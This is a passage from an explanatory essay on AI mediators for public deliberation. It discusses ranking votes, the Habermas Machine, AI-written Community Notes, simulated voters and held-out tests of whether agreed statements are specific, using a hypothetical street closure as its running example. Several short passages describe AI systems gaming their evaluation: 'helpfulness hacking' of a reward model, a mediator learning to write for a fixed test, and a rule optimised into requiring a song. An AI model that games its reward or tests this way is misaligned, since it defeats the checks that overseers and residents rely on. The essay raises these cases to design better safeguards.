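| Recognise both sides' trauma | 90% | 0.27 | 2 |
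| Create an international fund to lay the foundations for a comprehensive solution | 93% | 0.33 | 3 |
| Include civil society in peacebuilding discussions | 94% | 0.29 | 4 |
| Create a global coalition to help rebuild Gaza | 93% | 0.31 | 5 |

The ranking score, a Dowdall score, gives a statement one point for each first place, half a point for each second place, a third of a point for each third place, and so on. The organisers averaged the points within each group and then across the three groups, so a larger group had no more influence than a smaller one. The runoff repeatedly removed the statement with the fewest first places among those remaining, again weighting the groups equally.

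The five demands received similar levels of agreement. The ceasefire came fourth, two percentage points behind the leader, but its ranking score of 0.88 was more than two and a half times that of any other demand. A ballot that didn't rank the ceasefire first could give it at most half a point, so at least about three quarters of participants ranked it first, weighting the groups equally.

The other places in the runoff are less informative. The ceasefire was never eliminated, so a ballot that put it first never counted toward any other demand. At most about a quarter of the weighted vote therefore decided the order of the other four demands. This may explain why the demand about trauma came second in the runoff despite having the lowest ranking score.

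The dialogue also produced five messages to people living in the region. A call to end occupation and settlement expansion had the lowest agreement, at 84%, but came second in the runoff. Its ranking score was 0.47, close to the highest score of 0.50. If the organisers had required 90% agreement in every group, they would have discarded it. A proposal for a regional coalition against violence and extremism had 92% agreement but a ranking score of 0.20, the score it would have got if everyone had ranked it fifth. Participants were willing to endorse it but preferred nearly everything else.

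Ranking can therefore favour a statement that matters a great deal to people over one with slightly more agreement, but this doesn't show that it favours definite statements. The ceasefire demand was more definite than a fund for an unspecified "comprehensive solution", because it named two acts that an outsider could check. It was also more urgent, and the rankings can't show whether people preferred it for its definiteness or its urgency. The winning message, "We all must condemn violence and promote human dignity", is about as general as the sentence on Mill Lane's safety. Konya and colleagues warn that scores based only on agreement may favour anodyne statements. Rankings may do the same when people rank a broad value above a particular policy.

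A ballot could test more directly whether residents prefer a specific statement by including a specific and a general version of the same proposal. Suppose all 100 residents endorse the safety sentence, and 80 of them also endorse the closure with a bay and would rather send that to the council. Counting endorsements selects the safety sentence by 100 to 80, but asking residents which text they prefer selects the closure by 80 to 20. Tomz and Van Houweling's experiment gives some reason to expect such preferences, since most respondents preferred a precise position to a blurred version of it when the candidates had no party labels.

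Participants can choose a specific statement over a vague one only if the specific one reaches the ballot. The peacebuilders ranked statements that came from answers with high bridging scores. A detailed proposal that two groups strongly supported and half of the third rejected would probably not have reached the ranking.

### Criticising a draft

Konya and colleagues suggest that a future process could go beyond distilling people's answers. A language model would propose new compromises, participants would criticise them, and a final vote would check the result. The Habermas Machine already works much like this. Group members criticise the winning draft in private, then choose between it and the best revision.

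Members can correct the reward model's errors through their rankings, but only among the drafts they see. In the full system, each of those drafts has won a simulated election among 16 candidates. Tessler and colleagues say in a later essay that they included no special mechanism to make the candidates diverse, beyond preventing exact duplicates. If the reward model wrongly predicts that everyone will dislike a detailed closure plan, the members may never see a draft that includes one.

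As a remedy, the essay suggests that the system could show members its predictions about them and let them correct mistakes, or ask a clarifying question when a prediction is uncertain. The father might see that the system predicts he would reject every closure, and explain that he would accept one with a bay. A closure would then do better in the simulated election, so correcting a prediction can sometimes make the final statement more definite. But if he really would reject every closure, he would have nothing to correct, and the safety sentence would keep its advantage.

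A written criticism contains more information than a ranking because it can give a reason. The drafting model uses the criticism to write revisions, and the reward model uses it to predict how the critic will rank them. Neither use determines whether the revisions become more specific. Here are some ways a mediator could respond to criticisms of a plan to close Mill Lane.

| Criticism | A more definite revision | A vaguer revision |
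|---|---|---|
| "It doesn't say whether I can let my daughter out." | Parents may stop for up to two minutes. | The scheme should respect families' needs. |
| "My supplier comes at 8:30." | The closure exempts deliveries to shops. | The town should restrict traffic where practicable. |
| "I don't want speed bumps as well." | The town should close the lane and not install speed bumps. | The town should consider a range of measures. |

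The vaguer revisions remove the immediate cause of complaint and might also win over other people. The system again chooses by predicted rankings, so it selects the more definite revision only if members are predicted to prefer it.

Tessler and colleagues found evidence that criticisms changed the statements' positions. They used numerical representations of meaning to place each text on a scale from disagreeing to agreeing with the question. In groups that started out divided, the minority averaged 29% of members. Its opinions had a weight of 0.29 in the initial statements, matching its size, and 0.36 in the revised ones. The critique round thus moved the statements toward the minority, whom the first drafts had satisfied less.

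That movement doesn't show whether the statements gained or lost content. Adding a delivery exemption would bring a closure plan closer to the florist's position, but deleting the closure hours might do the same.

*Habermas Machine*, an explainer on the forum LessWrong, describes one example from the experiments' supplementary materials, in which five people discussed whether voting should be compulsory. The first winning statement leaned against compulsion and proposed that the government invest in other ways of raising turnout, a compromise that none of the five had suggested. After the members criticised it, the revised statements kept this proposal and changed only minor details. Four members ended up opposing fines for non-voters. The fifth still disagreed, and had stopped taking part by the revision stage. This single example can't show how often a statement passes through critique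 almost unchanged.

Researchers could test the effect by asking members, before and after the revision, what the winning text permits. If half said beforehand that a parent may stop at 8:40, and all said so afterwards, the criticisms would have removed an ambiguity. If all said afterwards that the text no longer addressed the matter, the text would have become more general.

Private criticism also has a limitation that the peacebuilders' discussion of "justification" didn't have, because members of a Habermas Machine group never talk to one another. A driver who thinks "through traffic" excludes parents who stop has no reason to criticise the phrase, and she won't learn that a walker reads it differently unless the machine's text makes that clear. In *Computation and Deliberation*, published in Communications of the ACM, the philosopher of technology Henrik Skaug Sætra argues that the machine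 may produce a compromise in wording that leaves the underlying tension unresolved. He also worries that people who consider AI neutral will examine the substance of its statements less critically. His argument is conceptual, and he doesn't measure how often either happens. The members did write criticisms and preferred revisions that took account of them, so they weren't simply accepting whatever the machine wrote, but they could object only to problems they had noticed.

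### Keeping people as the raters

On Community Notes, participants' votes determine which notes the public sees. Li and colleagues propose training AI writers on these ratings and having them compete with human writers in a single pool, with only people rating the notes. They argue that trust in a note comes from who evaluated it rather than who drafted it. A reader who distrusts professional fact-checkers may accept a note because people who usually disagree found it helpful. If a model rated the notes instead, the programme could become another form of top-down fact-checking.

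Human rating also limits the damage from errors in a reward model. Under the proposal, an AI writer would train on predicted ratings and might learn to use phrases that the reward model scores too highly. Human raters who didn't share this error could still reject the notes. Using the same reward model to select notes for publication would remove that check. Human raters can't protect against phrases that people overvalue themselves. Li and colleagues call exploiting such weaknesses "helpfulness hacking".

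The main practical limit is the raters' time. Suppose volunteers provide 10,000 ratings a day and a note needs 25 for a reliable score. They can judge 400 notes a day. If AI writers raise submissions from 400 to 4,000 a day, the average note gets 2.5 ratings, too few to judge it. The alternative is to have something other than the raters choose which 400 notes they see.

Li and colleagues propose a prescreening system that could direct raters to the posts and notes that matter most, and group near-identical notes so that raters see a few distinct ones instead of repeated versions of the same argument. If the system kept the notes with the highest predicted scores, it would bring back the selection by prediction that human rating was meant to check, and any bland notes it favoured would displace others before the vote. Choosing a varied set gives raters a better chance of finding a specific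 note.

Another proposal is that when a claim reappears in a new post, the system should reuse a note that people have already approved for it. An AI system could make small edits to fit the new context, and users could vote against a bad match. This would make many new ratings unnecessary, but it could reward general notes. A note that old pictures often circulate after disasters fits hundreds of posts, but it tells readers less about each one than a note giving the date and place of a particular photograph, which fits only posts that use that photograph.

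AI assistants could also help people rate faster. In one version, one model criticises a note's sources and logic, another defends them, and the rater decides between the two. Li and colleagues hope this would stop people from rating notes on how persuasive they sound, though they accept that the assistants could also make mistakes. Such help may matter more as the number of notes grows, because a hurried rater can judge a note's tone in seconds but may need several minutes to check its source. For a vague note, the criticism could include the question of what evidence would prove it wrong.

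### Replacing voters with simulations

An organiser short of voters might replace them with simulations, such as the AI representatives in *Habermolt*. This would be safe only if simulated groups agreed about as often as real ones, and on the same things.

Shao (2026), in *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task*, compared language-model groups with human groups that had discussed the Wason task. This logic puzzle asks which cards to turn over to test a rule such as "a card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other". The correct choice is every vowel and every odd number, and many people get it wrong. Shao recreated 100 of the human discussions with language models. Each simulated member started with one real person's answer from before the discussion, and didn't see what the people said in the discussion itself.

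About a fifth of the people never posted a message, while the simulated members almost always did. The human rate of agreement therefore depends on whether silent members count. Everyone agreed in 24% of the groups if silent members' last recorded answers are included, but in 57% if only people who posted are counted. For a fairer comparison, Shao also looked at the 45 groups in which every person had posted.

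| Groups in which everyone had spoken | Ended in full agreement |
|---|---|
| People | 51.1% |
| Simulation, chat mode | 85.2% |
| Simulation, reasoning mode | 95.6% |

A comparison based on the answers people submitted in 98 groups gave gaps of 34 and 44 percentage points, almost the same as in the other comparison. Shao chose both comparisons after seeing the main results, so they are less reliable than a planned test. But the planned test, which counted silent members, found even larger gaps.

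When Shao replaced the puzzle's letters and numbers with neutral words, so that the models couldn't rely on remembering it, the simulated groups in reasoning mode still agreed 98.7% of the time. But 74% of all groups agreed on a wrong answer, so the higher agreement didn't come from finding the right one. Chat-mode members seem to have strongly influenced one another. On the original puzzle, 87% of their groups reached full agreement when members could see one another's messages, compared with 31% when they couldn't.

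These results may not transfer to a dispute about Mill Lane, which has no correct answer. Shao also simulated five student groups, 20 people in all, discussing the ethics of using AI in hiring. The simulated members made the opposite error, holding on to their opinions more stubbornly than the students had. That sample is too small to establish a pattern, but it is a reason not to correct a simulated vote by subtracting 34 points. The main experiment also used two modes of a single DeepSeek model. Qwen, a model from another family, also agreed more often than people did, but that comparison didn't adjust for silent members.

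Shao's study didn't test a reward model like the Habermas Machine's, which doesn't simulate a conversation. Predictions of how people will respond may still be good enough to narrow a thousand drafts to a few for people to judge. Shao's results are a reason not to let a simulated discussion replace that judgement, especially if the organisers then present the simulated agreement as the town's.

A real vote also shows who didn't take part. If 80 of 100 residents vote on the closure and 76 endorse it, the town can report support from 95% of voters or 76% of all residents, and should say which it means. A simulation that supplied answers for the other 20 might report 96 endorsements, and the council couldn't tell that 20 of them were simulated.

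## Held-out checks

A held-out check uses people, questions or cases that played no part in producing or selecting the statement. It tests whether the mediator used the participants' opinions and whether they would all apply the winning text in the same way, neither of which a vote by the participants can show. Machine-learning researchers routinely hold back test data because a model can do well on examples it has seen without learning anything that carries over to new ones.

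### Leaving out a member's opinion

Bakker and colleagues tested whether their system's statements suited each group or would have pleased almost anyone. In groups of five, they generated some statements from only three or four members' opinions, without telling the group. All five then rated the results. Members whose opinions had been left out agreed less, by an average of 0.47 points on the seven-point scale (confidence interval 0.21 to 0.73). Their quality ratings were only 0.10 points lower, which could be due to chance (confidence interval −0.05 to 0.25).

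To see what such a gap means, suppose a mediator writes two statements about Mill Lane, one without the florist's opinion and one with it. Here are three things it might do, with invented ratings from the florist.

| Text without her opinion | Text with her opinion | Her ratings | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make the lane safer for children | Make the lane safer for children | 5 and 5 | 0 |
| Make the lane safer for children | Make the lane safer for children while respecting the needs of shopkeepers | 5 and 6 | 1 |
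| Close the lane from 8:00 to 9:00 | Close the lane from 8:00 to 9:00, except to deliveries | 2 and 6 | 4 |

A purely generic statement reads the same whichever opinions the mediator has seen, so members whose opinions were left out should like it as much as the others do. The gap Bakker and colleagues found is therefore good evidence that their statements depended on what the members wrote, but not that anyone could act on them. In the second row, the florist's rating rises because the text mentions people like her, but the engineer still doesn't know whether to let the van through. An average gap of 0.47 could come from many small courtesies like this mention or from a few real exemptions.

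The lack of a gap wouldn't prove that a statement was vague, either. If a second shopkeeper had also asked for a delivery exemption, leaving out the florist's opinion would change nothing. In about half of the rounds in the main evaluation, all the members started on the same side of the question, so leaving out one opinion may have made little difference. If the whole gap came from the other half of the rounds, it would be about 0.9 points in those rounds.

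Comparing what the two texts permit would be a stricter test than comparing their ratings. Adding the florist's opinion has changed the content if it changes whether a van may stop at 8:30, but only the tone if both texts treat every vehicle the same way.

An organiser could instead show the statement to residents who had no part in the process. This is a useful test of whether the rest of the town would accept a closure, but a poor test for vagueness, because these residents would endorse the safety sentence as readily as the participants did.

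### Trying new topics

The same researchers also held out questions from training. They wrote 152 questions by hand, had a language model generate thousands more, and kept 2,922 after removing unsuitable ones. Software sorted these by topic into 110 clusters, one of which had 25 questions about taxes on food. The researchers held out some entire clusters, totalling 302 questions, and another 300 questions on topics that did appear in training. Holding out whole clusters makes the test harder, because training on a question about a junk-food tax helps a model answer one about taxing groceries.

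In one test, participants rated the system's statements alongside the opinions that other members of their group had written.

| How often participants preferred the system's text | Familiar topics | New topics |
|---|---|---|
| Average statement against average opinion | 78% | 76% |
| Best statement against best opinion | 65% | 59.5% |

The intervals around the two figures in each row overlap. The system also beat simpler versions of itself by similar margins on new and familiar topics, although that comparison is less clean because groups had four members for new topics and five for familiar ones.

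These results are evidence against one kind of failure, in which the system learns which phrases are popular in arguments about food taxes but can't help with other subjects. They are weak evidence about vagueness, because vague wording transfers between topics more easily than specific proposals do. "We should balance the needs of everyone affected" would suit a question about speed limits, school uniforms or the monarchy. A mediator that proposed definite compromises would need to know something about each subject, and might do worse on an unfamiliar one. Steady endorsement across topics therefore doesn't show whether a mediator is very capable or very evasive.

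The test would be more informative if researchers also measured how definite the statements were on familiar and new topics. If endorsement held up on new topics but participants could settle fewer cases with the text, the mediator would be using vagueness to make up for missing information.

A statement that Bakker and colleagues present as a randomly chosen example shows what such a measurement could add. Three people had given their opinions on lowering speed limits. One wanted lower limits, one thought the limits were mainly fine, and one wanted to keep the higher limits but reduce some of the lower ones, such as 30 mph in built-up areas. The statement describes current limits as appropriate and recommends stricter enforcement, particularly near schools, and more education about driving too fast. A police force could act on the enforcement recommendation, but a council could not tell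 whether the statement supports cutting the limit outside a school from 30 to 20 mph. Describing current limits as appropriate seems to count against the cut, while recommending more care near schools seems to favour it. All three people could endorse the statement without anyone finding out which interpretation they had in mind.

### Asking people to apply the text

In 1863, the Liverpool merchant William Winter Raffles agreed to sell 125 bales of cotton arriving from Bombay on the ship Peerless. Two ships called Peerless sailed from Bombay that season. The buyers meant the one that left in October and Raffles meant the one that left in December, so the court held that they had never made a true agreement. Hall and Paschal (2026) retell the case in *Can AI Fix Bad Rules?* to introduce their work on contracts. The wording was specific and both sides had endorsed it, but asking each of them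 when the ship would sail would have exposed the misunderstanding.

A case-application test does this deliberately by asking people who have endorsed a text to decide separately what it implies for concrete situations that nobody used in drafting it. DELTA, the ambiguity measure described earlier, works on the same principle. Two other studies, from 2025 and 2026, had language models apply rules or principles to concrete cases. Their results show what such tests can find and where they can go wrong.

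He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025), in *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*, which later appeared in *PNAS*, tested rules for AI systems. They adapted 56 rules from the principles that the company Anthropic published for its Claude models, and had five other language models judge whether chatbot responses in real conversations complied with each rule. If p is the share of judges who say that a response complies, the disagreement about it is the entropy

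D = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

D is 0 when the judges are unanimous, 0.72 when they split four to one, and 1 when they split evenly. For 20 of the 56 rules, at least one judge dissented in more than half of the conversations. For the rule that a response must "indicate a desire solely for humanity's benefit", this happened in more than 85%.

He and colleagues tried two remedies. One was to tell the judges how to read a rule, using 12 strategies adapted from the principles courts use to interpret statutes. On Mill Lane, a judge told to read narrowly, by the rule's wording, might let parents stop, because a driver who stops isn't going through. A judge told to read broadly, by its purpose, might refuse because the aim is to keep cars away from children. For the five rules tested, disagreement was at or near its highest without this guidance. But no single strategy helped with every rule,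 and for the rule about humanity's benefit, only one of the 12 removed more disagreement than it created. Residents could attach a reading instruction to their statement, but they would have to accept it before signing, because an instruction the council chose afterwards would decide which camp won.

The other remedy was to rewrite the rules. A second model proposed new wordings, and the researchers favoured those that produced less disagreement among 12 simulated readers, each following one of the strategies. They then measured the results on 5,000 conversations kept out of the process.

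| Original rule: a response must… | Rewritten rule: a response must… | Disagreement before | Disagreement after |
|---|---|---|---|
| discourage and oppose torture, slavery and cruelty | not promote or condone them | 0.265 | 0.027 |
| respect everyone's privacy, reputation and property rights | not infringe upon them | 0.345 | 0.096 |
| minimise long-term risks for humanity | prioritise actions that reduce them | 0.337 | 0.016 |

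(The first two rules are shortened here.) Most of the seven people who compared these rewrites with the originals thought that they largely kept the meaning. Yet the first rewrite is less demanding. A recipe for soup does nothing to discourage torture, so readers can disagree about whether it meets the original rule, but it plainly meets the rewrite because it doesn't promote torture. The rewrite is less ambiguous partly because nearly every response satisfies it. A mediator rewarded for agreement about cases could likewise replace the sentence about through traffic with one that no driver could break. A case test therefore has to record whether the text rules anything out, as well as whether people agree.

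A text can also leave open how its parts fit together. Clifford, Amir and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction*, studied lists of principles that language models had inferred from people's choices between pairs of chatbot responses. They used each list to predict further choices in two ways. In one, a language model read the whole list and chose a response. In the other, each principle counted as a vote for one response, and the majority won. The two methods agreed on only 73% of the pairs, compared with 50% expected by chance. Rewriting the principles to make them clearer raised agreement to 78%.

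This figure describes two procedures rather than two groups of people, so it doesn't predict how often residents would disagree, but it does suggest which cases to ask them about. "Keep children safe" and "keep the shops supplied" may each be clear enough, but they conflict when a van arrives at 8:30, and the text may not specify which comes first. Clifford and colleagues also point out that a model applying a vague list can fill the gaps with its own preferences. If the engineer applies a statement without difficulty, she may be doing the same, so a case test needs several people who answer independently.

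Some disagreement comes from inconsistency. Different models applying the same principle to the same pair of responses disagreed about 28% of the time over which response the principle favoured, but a single model changed its own answer about 20% of the time when asked again. Asking each resident about one or two cases twice would give a similar baseline for their inconsistency.

### Whether clarity scores predict disputes

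Hall and Paschal graded the wording of contracts instead of asking readers to apply them to cases, then checked the grades against actual disputes. A language model scored 10,000 contracts from the prediction markets Kalshi and Polymarket from 0 to 3 on each of ten possible flaws. Given one disputed and one undisputed contract, the scores identified the disputed one about three times in four. Contracts with the worst overall grade were 3.4 times as likely to end in a dispute as those with the best. The flaws that best predicted disputes were a vaguely defined question, uncertainty about which person or organisation counted, and no named source for settling the bet.

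Hall and Paschal caution that the model may have known about some of the disputes from its training. They add that events that are hard to judge may also be hard to write contracts about, in which case clearer wording might not have prevented the disputes.

A score like this is of limited use because disputes are rare. *What Prediction-Market Contracts Reveal at Launch* (2026) examined 529,408 markets, and traders disputed only 1,634 of them (0.31%). Its predictions ranked a disputed market above an undisputed one 78% of the time, slightly better than Hall and Paschal's. At roughly that accuracy, a screen could catch 70% of the disputed markets while wrongly flagging 30% of the rest. It would flag about 159,000 markets, and only one in 140 of those would be disputed.

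Statements about divisive local questions probably lead to disputes much more often. If 30% did, the same screen would be right about half of the statements it flagged. That would be accurate enough for choosing phrases for residents to examine, but not for rejecting a statement without asking anyone what it means. A lack of disputes also doesn't prove that a text is clear. The contract would have caused no trouble if only one of the ships called Peerless had sailed that year.

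### A protocol for one statement

A town could combine the three checks as follows.

1. Before the mediator drafts anything, the engineer, the school and some shopkeepers write 36 situations that could arise on Mill Lane, including some in which residents' aims conflict. The town clerk keeps them from the mediator and from the residents taking part.
2. The town tries the mediator on two unrelated questions that its developers didn't use in training, such as library hours and lighting in the park. Participants vote on the statements and then apply them to cases. If they endorse a text but can't agree on what it permits, the developers have work to do before the mediator starts on Mill Lane.
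3. The mediator writes its statement from the opinions of 40 residents. It also writes versions that leave out one or two opinions, and the residents rate them without knowing whose opinions are missing.
4. The clerk draws 12 of the 36 cases. Each resident who endorsed the statement says privately whether it permits each case, forbids it or doesn't settle it, regardless of what they would prefer.

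Suppose the mediator produces this statement: "Recognising the value of local shops, the town should close Mill Lane to through traffic from 8:00 to 9:00 on school days." Of the 40 residents, 32 endorse it. Here are their answers to four of the cases.

| Case | Permits | Forbids | Doesn't settle |
|---|---|---|---|
| A commuter drives across at 8:15 | 0 | 32 | 0 |
| A van stops at 8:30 to deliver to the florist | 29 | 1 | 2 |
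| A parent stops at 8:40 to let a child out | 15 | 14 | 3 |
| The council fines drivers who ignore the closure | 1 | 1 | 30 |

The engineer can stop the commuter and let the van through. The parent's case shows that "through traffic" is ambiguous, so the residents have to decide what it means. They agree that the text doesn't mention fines. They can add a sentence about fines or leave the matter to the council, but either way they know about the gap.

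The remedy should depend on whether people are uncertain or disagree. *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text* describes earlier work by Quan Ze Chen and Amy Zhang, who found that giving people more context reduced their individual uncertainty, while deliberation reduced disagreement between them. Using the same remedy for every case tended to improve one problem and worsen the other. Residents who can't tell whether the florist's van counts as traffic may only need to know how long it stops. The 15 residents who are sure of one answer about parents and the 14 who are sure of the opposite need to talk to each other.

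Suppose that without the florist's opinion, the mediator leaves out the words about local shops, and the florist's rating falls from 6 to 5. The full statement passes the test that Bakker and colleagues used, because including her opinion raised her agreement. But both versions let the van stop at 8:30, so her opinion doesn't change what the engineer will do. That may be fine, since the closure already allows her deliveries. If the father's opinion also changed only his rating, and parents still couldn't tell whether they may stop, the mediator would have acknowledged his objection without answering it.

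Twelve cases can't reveal every disagreement. If signers would disagree about 20% of all the situations that will arise, and the 12 cases are like a random sample of all those situations, the chance that signers disagree about none of the 12 is 0.8¹², or about 7%.

### Why the check has to stay separate

That 7% is tolerable for one statement, but not if the mediator can keep trying. Suppose it writes 20 drafts, each of which would divide its signers on a different fifth of situations, and the town tests them all on the same 12 cases. The chance that at least one passes by luck is 1 − 0.93²⁰, or about 76%, so a pass means very little even though nobody has cheated. Testing a draft that passed on 12 new cases would reveal the division 93% of the time.

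Training the mediator to pass the test would be worse, because it could learn to write for the test. It might add a clause for each of the 12 cases and leave "through traffic" undefined in every other case. He et al. saw something similar with one of their methods, in which they showed a model a few difficult conversations, asked it to improve a rule, and repeatedly kept the version with the least disagreement. The rule that a response must minimise long-term risks for humanity became a demand for "at least one original, sustainable, and safety-promoting song or rhyme", probably because readers seldom disagree about whether a response contains one.

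Testing on new conversations alone probably wouldn't have caught this, since readers could apply the song rule just as consistently to those. People caught it by checking whether the rewrite still meant the same thing as the original. A town therefore needs some checks of a different kind from whatever the mediator optimises. If developers start rewarding agreement about cases, residents should also ask whether the text still answers the original question, and the engineer should ask what the text would stop her from doing.

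Even if the town uses a check only to accept or reject finished statements, the check still selects somewhat among them. If the residents define "through traffic" after seeing the parent's case, they have used that case in drafting, so it is no longer held out. The clerk should retire the first 12 cases and draw another 12 for the revised text. With 36 cases, the town can test three versions. If the third also fails, it is better to publish it with a list of the cases that divide its signers than to keep revising until a version passes by chance.

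The check also needs new readers. Residents who have spent an evening arguing about parents who stop may all give the same answer afterwards because they remember the argument, even if the wording still allows both readings. The warden who enforces the closure next year won't have been there, so the clerk can show the revised statement to a dozen people who haven't seen the earlier one and ask them about the same situations. Once the closure begins, the engineer can record every dispute at the barrier. The record will include situations the cases didn't cover, which the clerk can use to test the next statement.
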